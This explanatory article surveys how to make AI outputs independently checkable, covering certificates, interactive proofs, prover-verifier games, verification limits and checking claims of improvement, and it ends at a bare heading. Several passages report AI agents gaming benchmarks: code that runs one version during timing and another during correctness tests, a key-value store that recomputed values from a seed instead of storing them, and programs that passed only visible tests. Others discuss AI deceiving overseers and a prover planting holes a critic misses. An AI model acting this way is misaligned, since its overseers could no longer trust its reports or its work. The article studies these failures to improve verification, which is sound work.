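# Designing AI systems whose outputs can be independently verified

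## What makes an AI output independently checkable

An AI output is independently checkable when someone who does not trust the system, and could not have produced the output themselves, can still find out whether it is right. Language models now give users proofs, programs and schedules that those users could not have written, so the usual check, review by someone at least as skilled, is often unavailable. Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models, because users of a complicated program cannot tell from its answer alone whether a bug has made it wrong. One remedy is to have the program produce, along with its answer, evidence that a much simpler program can check.

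### The parts of a check

Every check starts from a claim about a particular input and output, such as "this schedule has no conflicts". The claim's meaning depends on a specification, which states precisely what an output must satisfy to count as correct. The prover is the system that produces the answer and tries to get it accepted; nobody has to trust it. It may also supply a certificate, which is evidence that lets someone confirm the answer without redoing the work. Some answers need no certificate. For example, anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. The checker (papers often say "verifier") is the program, model or person that accepts or rejects the output. The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for an accepted output to be correct, from the checker's code to the computer that runs it.

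*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with the problem of deciding whether a graph has a two-colouring. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. It has a two-colouring if one can paint every node red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program for this problem returns only yes or no, which gives the user no way to tell whether the answer is right.

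A square graph has four nodes, A, B, C and D, and edges AB, BC, CD and DA. Its nodes can be coloured so that no edge has the same colour at both ends, and the certificate is the colouring itself: A red, B green, C red, D green. The checker compares the two ends of each edge. All four edges join a red node to a green one, so the checker accepts.

Suppose a graph has three nodes, 1, 2 and 3, with an edge between every two of them. Two colours are not enough to give the nodes at both ends of every edge different colours. A table of all eight possible colourings, each with its clash, would prove this, but the table doubles in size with each added node. A better certificate is a cycle with an odd number of edges, here 1–2–3–1. The checker confirms that the graph contains all three edges, that the walk returns to its start, and that three is odd. If node 1 is red, node 2 must be green and node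 3 must be red, so the edge from 3 back to 1 joins two red nodes. The same clash occurs on any cycle of odd length.

The program finds these certificates with little extra computation. It colours one node red, that node's neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour each node took its colour from. If an edge has the same colour at both ends, the program follows the record from each end back to the starting node. The two paths are either both even or both odd in length, so their combined length is even, and adding the edge makes a loop of odd length.

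A user doesn't need to know any of this, and only has to see that an odd cycle rules out a two-colouring. The converse theorem, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, matters to whoever builds the prover, because it guarantees that there will always be a certificate to deliver.

### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that the checker accepts correct answers that come with proper evidence. Soundness means that it rejects wrong answers, whatever evidence comes with them. Write x for the input, y for the answer, w for the certificate, and ψ(x, y) for the statement that y meets the specification on x. For a checker C that makes no random choices:

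- Completeness: for all x and y with ψ(x, y), there is some w such that C accepts (x, y, w).
- Soundness: for all x, y and w, if C accepts (x, y, w), then ψ(x, y) holds.

Either is worthless alone. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

Some checkers toss coins, and some exchange messages with the prover where a simpler one would read a single certificate. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, who train models to deliver such proofs, give the conditions for a task with one right answer F\*(x). V is the checker and s is a small number, the soundness error:

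- Completeness: there is an honest prover P\* such that, for all x, Pr[V accepts (x, F\*(x)) after interacting with P\*] = 1.
- Soundness: for all provers P, all x and all y ≠ F\*(x), Pr[V accepts (x, y) after interacting with P] ≤ s.

Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the checker's specification.

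Neural networks and tired people do not meet such conditions perfectly, so an output is checkable only relative to a given checker, which must judge it with adequate completeness and soundness. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) require only that a checker recognise most correct solutions and seldom pass wrong ones after a limited amount of effort to fool it. They aim for legibility, which is how easily a person or weaker model can follow an output well enough to spot its errors. They train for it with a prover-verifier game, in which a prover learns to convince a checker while the checker learns to resist false arguments. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced this game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct is called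 the legibility tax. Developers can also train a model with a fixed program that checks its answers and gives a reward without relying on human opinion, which is called a verifiable reward.

When checkers are fallible, the two conditions conflict, because extra checks catch more bad outputs but also lead to more good ones being rejected. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who spot-checks a conference schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random. If the schedule has a conflict, a check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. Suppose J is 20 and exactly one requirement fails. It takes 59 random draws to push the chance of missing the fault below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be less work. If a bad schedule would break a quarter of the requirements, 11 draws are enough. But each extra check gives a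 person another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, has about an 80% chance of completing 11 checks without a mistake, but only about a 30% chance of completing 59.

### What "independent" requires

A checker is independent of the prover when it takes nothing from the prover except material to test. *ModelEquivBench* (2026), a benchmark for optimisation models written by language models, separates the code that builds certificates from the code that accepts them. The accepting code recomputes the required equations and inequalities exactly, and ignores the solver's status messages, the language model's text and any cached verdicts.

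The input needs the same protection. McConnell and colleagues point out that checking whether a sorting program's output is in order is not enough, because a program that always returned "1, 2, 3" would pass. The checker must also compare the output with the original list, so it needs a copy that the prover cannot alter.

An independent checker should also not share the prover's flaws, which makes a second language model a doubtful checker. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models acting as judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A checker that is right 95% of the time on average can still pass nearly all of a prover's mistakes if both go wrong on the same questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) pairs one language model as prover with another as checker and finds that the checker's accuracy fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam,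 a set of very hard expert questions. Near the limit of its knowledge, the checking model rejects good arguments and accepts bad ones.

The checker does not need to be able to solve the task. Amit and colleagues require it to use less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the computation itself and the prover would be pointless. A checker can also be much shorter than the program it checks. In LEDA, a widely used library of graph and geometry programs, the module that finds maximum matchings (a pairing problem explained below) has 280 lines and its checker has 26. For testing planarity, or whether a graph can be drawn without crossing edges, McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines for the program and 130 for the checker.

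Even a short checker has to be correct. *Progress on Certifying Algorithms*, by Mehlhorn and Schweitzer, describes work that proves the matching checker correct, partly in a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a machine can check. Users then have to trust other software instead of the checker's code, including the proof assistant's kernel, the small core that decides whether a formal proof is valid. The kernel also needs checking, as does whatever checks it. Having a checker verify itself does not end this regress, because a faulty checker might wrongly certify its own correctness, as *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes. Builders can reduce and document the software that must be trusted, but they cannot eliminate it.

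Anyone relying on a check must also trust the specification it uses. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) separates computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given certain inputs, from semantic verification, which would show that the output is true of the world. In the paper's example, a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation, although the drug label it retrieved contradicts one of the claims behind that recommendation. The figure may be accurate, but it measures only support and leaves out refutation, so even a flawless checker would pass the recommendation.

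A certificate can also prove less when an algorithm assumes something about its input that nobody has checked. Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a sorted list. Its certificate that the number is absent is a pair of neighbouring entries that the number falls between. Unless someone has checked that the list is sorted, this certificate proves only that the number is absent or the list is out of order.

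### From certifying algorithms to interactive proofs

A certifying algorithm delivers a certificate with every output, a practice much older than the name. For example, given 21 and 15, the extended form of Euclid's algorithm returns their greatest common divisor, 3, together with the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Any number that divides both 15 and 21 must divide the right-hand side, and therefore 3, so no common divisor can be larger than 3. Once the user also checks that 3 divides both numbers, they know it is the greatest common divisor.

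Certificates became a principle of software design after a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991, LEDA added a planarity test based on an algorithm known to be correct. In 1993, a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, two of LEDA's developers, a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The drawing was in effect a certificate that the program was wrong. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug and concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check.

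Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, also uses certificates. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a checker can test in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) gives the standard example of deciding whether a graph contains a path that visits every node exactly once. If such a path exists, a prover can present it and the checker can follow it. If none exists, nobody knows a short certificate that would prove this in general. Two-colouring, by contrast, has short certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers.

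*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) extended the notion of proof beyond those that can be "written down in a book", which NP covers, to those that can be "explained in class", where listeners ask questions. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time asks randomly chosen questions of a prover with unlimited computing power.

Their example concerns squares in modular arithmetic, where one keeps only the remainder after division by some number. Modulo 7 the non-zero squares are 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. The checker secretly picks a random non-zero number r and tosses a coin. On heads it sends r² to the prover, on tails 3r², and the prover has to name the toss. With r = 2 the message is 4 on heads and 5 on tails. If the claim is true, heads always gives a square and tails never does,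 so a powerful prover names every toss correctly. Had the prover falsely claimed that 2 is not a square, the message would be a random square either way and would carry no trace of the coin. The prover could only guess, and would survive 20 rounds with a chance of about one in a million. (Modulo 7 anyone can list the squares. For very large composite numbers nobody knows a fast method, and there the exchange earns its keep.)

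The checker in this exchange never learns how the prover tells squares from non-squares. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that it needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. This protocol also depends on keeping the results of those tosses secret. Repeating a protocol and taking a majority vote reduces the error further, according to the 1989 journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff). Amit and colleagues cite the 1992 result that every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. Working tools also use the idea, including *iSMC* (2026), a program that verifies the behaviour of system designs and certifies its results interactively.

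### Explanations, average scores and proofs about weights

An explanation of how a model reasoned does not verify what it produced. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is correct, from legibility, which lets a reader verify the solution without considering how the model reached it. Even a faithful explanation may describe bad reasoning, and explanations that models write about themselves may not be faithful. Zhang and colleagues therefore count an explanation as evidence only where its content passes a check. The organiser with the schedule compares entries with fixed records of speakers and rooms, and doesn't need to know how the model built the schedule.

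A model's average accuracy doesn't establish that any particular answer is correct. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and receives the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions. A sound checker would give him evidence about this specific answer, because it would probably reject 42 if 42 were wrong.

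Even with a soundness error of 1%, far more than 1% of accepted answers can be wrong. If a model is right on only one question in a hundred and always proves its right answers, while the checker accepts the full 1% of its wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. The error has to be small compared with how often the prover is right, which is one reason repetition matters so much. A proof can also be about a model's average performance. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops protocols for statistical guarantees about a model, but with such a guarantee alone, Bob would still not know whether the answer 42 is correct.

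Proofs about a model's weights, the numbers set during training, concern the model itself rather than any particular output. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose an evaluation and receive a cryptographic proof of its result for one fixed version of a model. This stops a developer from reporting one model's score for another, but it does not show whether any given answer is correct. Some researchers go further and use access to a model's internals to prove guarantees about its performance. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) considers these guarantees stronger than its own, which rely only on querying the model, but says the approach does not yet scale to the problems and models it considers. Checking an output directly does not require examining the weights. If the check is sound, an answer that passes is correct even if someone has tampered with the system that produced it.

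### "Correct" and "better than before"

Many useful claims about an output are comparative, such as that a program is faster than the old one or that a plan is cheaper. Comparison can be much easier to check than correctness. For instance, a matching is a set of edges in which no two share a node. In the square from the colouring example, the single edge AB is a matching, and so is the pair AB and CD. To verify that the pair is a larger matching, the checker confirms that both edges belong to the graph and share no node, then counts them.

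The claim that the pair is the largest possible matching is stronger and needs its own certificate. For the square, nodes A and C can serve as that certificate. Every edge touches A or C, and two edges of a matching cannot share a node, so no matching has more than two edges. This method does not give a tight bound for the triangle, because covering its three edges takes two nodes while its largest matching has one edge. The triangle's certificate must also use the fact that three nodes cannot form two separate pairs. Mehlhorn and Schweitzer describe the general certificate, which combines both kinds of argument and works for every graph, though proving that it always exists is hard.

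Calling an output "better" also requires a measure and a baseline, and the checker must be able to compute the measure. In the matching case, the measure is the number of edges. Amit and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which the task is to report how many primes there are up to a given number below a billion, and the penalty shrinks as the answer gets closer to the truth. One of two wrong answers will usually be better than the other, but a checker can't tell which without the true count, or at least bounds tight enough to separate the two.

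## Which tasks are easier to check than to do

Checking an answer can take a fraction of a second or several years, depending on what the check requires. It might require doing a calculation, running a program, waiting for an event in the world, or an argument among experts.

| Kind of check | Example | What the check costs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short certificate | The factors of a large number | A moment of arithmetic | Almost nothing |
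| Formal proof | A theorem written for a proof assistant | Little computer time, but someone must first write out every step | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Test or simulation | A program run on sample inputs | One run per case, plus the work of building the tests | Every case nobody tried |
| Delayed outcome | Whether a treatment helps patients | Months or years, plus any harm a bad answer does meanwhile | Which part of the work caused the result |
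| Expert judgement only | Whether a research proposal is promising | Hours of scarce people's time | Whether the experts are right |

A claim that one answer improves on another can fall into any of these rows.

### Short certificates and formal proofs

In 1991, as Scientific American recounts, the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of secret primes, and offered prizes for finding the primes. RSA-896, which the company added later, has 270 digits. Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored it on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors, which is all a checker needs. A computer can multiply the factors in far less than a second, and a person could do it on paper with 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit multiplications. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose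 product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does.

Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that finding the factors took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics processors running at once. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the 2020 record, for a smaller number, took roughly 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines. Core-years and GPU-years are different units, so the two figures do not show how much less computation factoring now requires. Both efforts took far more computation than checking the factors. RSA encryption depends on this difference, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers the 2,048-bit version still out of reach for conventional computers.

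The checker doesn't need to know how the prover found the factors. Eric Lu, who factored RSA-260 sixteen days before Weis's result, at first gave almost no details beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil", which Scientific American took for a joke. His factor could still be confirmed because dividing RSA-260 by it leaves no remainder.

Certificates of this kind also exist for less obvious claims. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions certificates proving that a large number is prime, and others proving that a solution to certain optimisation problems is the best possible. A phone can check some of these certificates after a powerful computer has done the search.

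A counterexample works the same way. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The map's partial derivatives determine a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. Where it is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that points close together go to different places. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, with an inverse also made of polynomials. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Fable, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

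Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in full. With u standing for 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. It is almost immediately clear that (0, 0, −1/4) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map sends two different points to the same output, so it has no inverse. The remaining step is to compute the determinant, which is −2 everywhere.

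Anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can do this check, but finding the map was harder. The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to vanish, and the map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map.

A formal proof can also cover the reasoning around the arithmetic. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) present a proof for the proof assistant Isabelle, dated the day of Alpöge's announcement. It establishes that the determinant uses the true partial derivatives, that the map has no polynomial inverse, and that adding unchanged coordinates gives counterexamples in every higher dimension. They had AI help in writing the proof, but this does not weaken it, because Isabelle checks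 every step regardless of who wrote it. An ordinary written proof takes much more work to check, since a qualified reader has to follow it and fill in what its author left out.

### Tests, outcomes and opinions

Most software has no certificate of correctness, so people check it by running it. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, counts "this code passes a specific test" among the claims that are easy to verify and "this code fulfils its specification" among the hard ones. A specification covers every run the program could make, while a test covers only one. Even so, testing software can be much easier than building it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which links how easily AI can be trained on a task to how easily the task can be checked, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which anyone can quickly try out.

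Some answers can be checked only after their effects are seen in the world. A programmer who adds a feature can show at once that it runs, but may not learn for months whether users wanted it. Even then, the outcome may not show who was right. John Wentworth, in a comment under his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (discussed below), imagines a hundred workers building one expensive product that fails if any of them makes a mistake. When the product fails after launch, the worker who built the backup connector cannot tell whether the connector was at fault, because isolating the faulty part would be a large project of its own.

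When neither a test nor an outcome is available in time, people rely on judgement, which is not always hard. Cunningham counts "is this joke funny?" among the questions that are easy to check, because human opinion is the standard. Checking is harder when the truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as with a medical finding, because the expert can only estimate it.

A task can also move from one row of the table to another, depending on whether the checker has the answer. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a program can mark competition mathematics instantly if it has the answer key. Without the key, checking a bare final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Developers who train a model on such questions can therefore check its answers easily, but the model's users can't, because they bring it questions nobody has answered.

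### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some tasks that are quick to check are also quick to do, such as two-colouring a graph. Computer scientists use a logic problem called 3-SAT to study how much longer a task can take to do than to check. An instance is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a or b or not c" and "not a or c or d", with up to three ways to satisfy each condition. Setting a and d to true satisfies both, and one pass through the list confirms it. Finding a setting that satisfies every condition is harder, since n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations.

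The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed δ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest instances with n variables. AI systems refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI released its refutation with a machine-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input.

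The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Suppose it grew like the square root of n. A problem with 10,000 variables would then take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for trying every combination of values. But 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far too many to run, and 2^√n grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The refutation therefore leaves open whether P equals NP, as The New York Times (2026) notes in *How AI Just Blew Up a Key Tenet of Computer Science*. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and the question is whether it contains every problem in NP. The refutation shows that solving 3-SAT takes less computation than most experts had assumed, but it doesn't change how much computation is needed to check a proposed solution. Many results that relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard have lost their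 support.

### Wentworth's halting example

People often cite the belief that P and NP differ as grounds for a broader slogan, that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the slogan assumes its conclusion. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify in the first place. He offers a case outside it:

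1. Choose a property of programs: the program halts, meaning that it eventually stops running.
2. The generation task is to write one program with this property. "Print 1, then stop" will do.
3. The verification task is to take any program at all and determine whether it halts. No algorithm can do this.

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "halts" and stopping if it is "does not halt". Either verdict would be wrong, so the checker can't exist. Running a program doesn't solve the problem either, because a program still going after a year might stop in the next second or never.

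Several replies to Wentworth's post focus on who chooses the program. Someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any that is hard to judge. One commenter would just say "try again" if given a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. A checker could, for instance, accept only programs with no loops or recursive calls. It would never accept a program that runs forever, and although it would reject many programs that do halt, anyone who just needs one that halts could easily write one that passes.

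Another commenter attributes the difficulty to missing evidence. Wentworth's generator supplies a program without any argument that it halts, so the checker has to find that argument alone. Similarly, a product of two primes is easy to make by multiplication, but a checker may have to factor it to recognise it without help. A checker who also receives the primes has very little work to do. RSA-896 was made this way, and anyone can now confirm that it is a product of two primes because Weis has published them. The halting example shows that checking can be harder than doing when the checker must handle any input without a certificate. It is much weaker evidence about work whose requirements people can set when they commission it.

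Most of the tasks people care about may be commissioned ones. Commenters point out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort the fraud took. Wentworth answers that these examples are a biased sample, because people outsource the work they can check. He also thinks reviewing is easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch everything. He suggests that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a flaw carried a death sentence. A commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

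### Errors that are easier to show than correctness

Many tasks are easy to check in only one direction. The Jacobian conjecture made a claim about every map of a certain kind, so a single counterexample refuted it, but no number of maps that fit the conjecture could have proved it. Nobody has yet found a proof or a counterexample for the two-dimensional case.

Software security has the same structure. A working attack proves that a program has a hole, and even a sceptic who cannot follow the explanation can watch the attack succeed. Showing that there is no hole requires an argument about every input an attacker might send. Claims that something exists, unlike claims that a program is secure, are easier to confirm than to refute. A satisfying assignment proves that a 3-SAT instance has a solution, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was incomplete.

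This is why some researchers want AI systems to criticise other systems' work. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike observes that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase but much better at judging whether a reported bug is real. People can therefore benefit from an AI critic without trusting it, because they can test each of its criticisms.

The result is harder to interpret when the critic reports nothing. Suppose half of all programs contain a hole, and the critic finds an existing hole 90% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance that the program has a hole falls from 50% to about 9%. This assumes the holes are accidental. A prover that can predict which holes the critic misses could insert only those, and then the lack of a report would be very weak evidence that the program has no holes. Fixing every reported hole and running the critic again does not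 help either, since the process ends when the critic finds nothing more, and the code may still contain many holes at that point.

### Whether people can delegate research to AI

Wentworth mainly argues against the hope that people could hand alignment research over to AI systems and check the results. He associates this hope with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans could not verify such contributions. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this argument probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says practical experience of research and development shows that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also expects that before AI systems become catastrophically dangerous, they will speed up research by generating ideas, spotting problems in them and proposing changes.

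Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, draws the opposite lesson from the objects in his house. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, such as the refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He argues that people who commission alignment research from AI systems would have the same problem, because they don't know exactly what they want or which details matter. He says a formal proof would not solve the problem even for the refrigerator, because he could not tell whether it assumed the right things about his long-term values.

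Part of this disagreement comes from conflating the claim that checking work is easier than doing it with the claim that checking ensures the work is good enough. One commenter replies that the refrigerator's hidden flaws matter only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Most people can tell that a bottle holds water but could not make one. This is a fair argument for delegating work rather than doing everything oneself, but it doesn't show that the result is good enough. Wentworth needs only one property that is both essential to safety and hard to verify, and his leading candidate is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving its overseers. He thinks a decent chance of catching each problem is not enough. Others in the discussion think overseers could learn from the deceptive behaviour they do catch and change how they train their systems.

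It is also unclear whether Christiano holds the view that Wentworth disputes. Commenters who know Christiano's work call Wentworth's description of it inaccurate, and Christiano did not reply under the essay. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that the point about verification is not part of his central hopes for alignment. Wentworth still sees a significant chance that outsourcing most alignment work will succeed, though he doesn't expect this to be the usual result.

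Whether checking is easier than doing probably depends on the kind of research. *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. It proposes using large amounts of this work to help make the remaining, "conceptual" work safe to automate. Leike's essay *Alignment MVP* is more hopeful about evaluating ideas, and says that judging whether an idea is promising is much easier than coming up with a good one.

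Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured that kind of judgement in *TASTE*, which asked language models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50%, but with so few pairs it would match at least 55 labels, or about 60%, roughly one time in 26. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra Scores Below Chance on TASTE*, and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

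These are poor results from systems that do well when answers are easy to check, and they count against using current models to judge research proposals. They are weaker evidence about the proposals' quality, because the labels are expert opinions. If people match those labels only about three times in four, some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes. Someone would have to carry out the proposed research to find out which.

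## Checking that an output is an improvement

Experts disagree about which of two research proposals is better partly because they have no agreed measure of quality. Where people do agree on a measure, a claim of improvement can be precise enough to check. It names a baseline b (the version to beat), a measure m, a gap g and a list of requirements. A new output y improves on b by at least g when:

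- m(y) − m(b) ≥ g, and
- y still meets every requirement on the list.

For a measure such as running time, where lower is better, the subtraction goes the other way.

When a design has few possible inputs, a checker can test all of them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and returns their sum modulo 256. Suppose an AI system claims that its design uses ten fewer logic gates than the current one. The checker can run the new design on all 65,536 pairs of inputs and count the gates in both designs. If the outputs are right and the count is at least ten lower, the claim is true. The claim doesn't cover speed or power consumption, so a buyer who cares about those needs to check them too.

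### Baselines, measures and requirements

A weak baseline makes improvement easy to show. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) compares an agent's version of a program with a degraded version and with the original. A score of 0 means the agent's version is no faster than the degraded one, and 100 means it is as fast as the original. This is a reasonable way to test whether agents can repair slow software, but an agent that scores 100 has not improved on the original program.

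The measure has to be steady enough to reveal an improvement. The same benchmark lets each program warm up for 90 seconds and then averages three measurements. It uses average response time because the number of requests handled per second levelled off under light load and varied with the hardware under heavy load.

The checker must also measure the performance of the same program it tests for correctness. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes agents whose code inspects what called it, then runs one version during timing and another during correctness tests. One detector catches this trick but misses other common ones, and a language model judge catches some of those. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) relies less on detection, because its graders build the timing program themselves and confirm that the function they time is the one the library calls.

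Requirements prevent an agent from gaining speed by sacrificing something else of value. The system-level benchmark gives a score of zero to any patch that makes the system faster by turning off security checks or the isolation that stops simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. But a requirement protects only what its tests cover, so a checker needs hidden tests to catch both deliberate tricks and unintended failures. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a program that passed 97% of the tests its agent could see and none of the hidden ones. In another case, an agent wrote a database with separate code for each kind of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined several features in one query. *SpecBench* does not treat this second case as deliberate, and finds that failures to combine features are much more common than deliberate tricks.

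### The database that stopped storing data

A key-value store is a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) measures the speed of AI-written stores by counting operations during a 30-second run, after loading the data. It reports a store's speed only if the store passes five fixed tests of how it behaves around crashes.

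One agent produced a key-value store that ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but Krentsel and colleagues explain that it stored none of the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only a seed, a starting number from which it could recompute any value on request. One of the benchmark's workloads has 250 million keys with values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes of values, and allows as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. A store that holds the actual values has to keep much of that data on disk, while a seed takes up a few bytes.

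The measured speed was real, and the store met every listed requirement, but the list omitted the requirement that a store keep whatever values its users supply. Few people would think to write that down, and Krentsel and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiments, say they didn't. They call this omission a requirement gap, which is a difference between what people want and what they have written down. The predictable test values were a separate fault, which they call a model gap, a difference between the test conditions and the world.

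The developers need to add the missing requirement and replace the predictable values. If they only add the requirement, the recomputed answers will still match and the tests will still pass. Random values would expose this program, but perhaps not one that discards any value the benchmark never reads back. Adding AI reviewers may not help much, because reviewers who work from the same incomplete list of requirements can miss the same omission.

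A formal proof helps if it covers the right property. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents repeatedly rewrote for speed. After each change, a proof assistant checked that compressing and then decompressing any data returns exactly the original. A program that only recognised the test files and regenerated them would fail this check, because the property must hold for all other files too. Speed had to be tested separately. On 212 megabytes of files, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds, about 21% less than the 5.77 seconds taken by a version in the programming language Rust. A program that merely copied its input would also return the original and be very fast, so a useful claim must also limit the size of the compressed file.

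### Faster and fastest

Lean-zip beat that Rust program, but other libraries were still faster. Showing that no program could be faster is harder, just as showing that a matching was the largest required its own certificate. Two results from OpenAI illustrate this difference.

The Fourier transform turns n samples of a signal into n numbers that describe its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n steps. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps.

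Checking such a claim mostly means counting operations. Suppose the algorithm is a linear circuit, in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. For a given signal length n, the checker counts the operations and runs the circuit on the n signals that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any other signal is a weighted sum of these, so if the circuit is right on all n of them, it is right on every signal of that length. A claim about all values of n also needs an argument that the construction keeps working as n grows.

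On 24 November OpenAI proved that, in the linear-circuit model, the transform takes about n√(log n) operations and no circuit can do it with substantially fewer. For about a million samples, log₂ n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, which gives 4.7 million operations, compared with 21 million for the standard method. These figures ignore constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice.

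Counting could not have established the "no fewer" part, because that part concerns every possible circuit. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof assistant Lean has checked OpenAI's proof. The October algorithm was an improvement whether or not anyone could find the minimum, so people who only want a faster transform don't need the November proof. Researchers need it to know when to stop searching, at least within this model of computation.

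### How many tests a small gap needs

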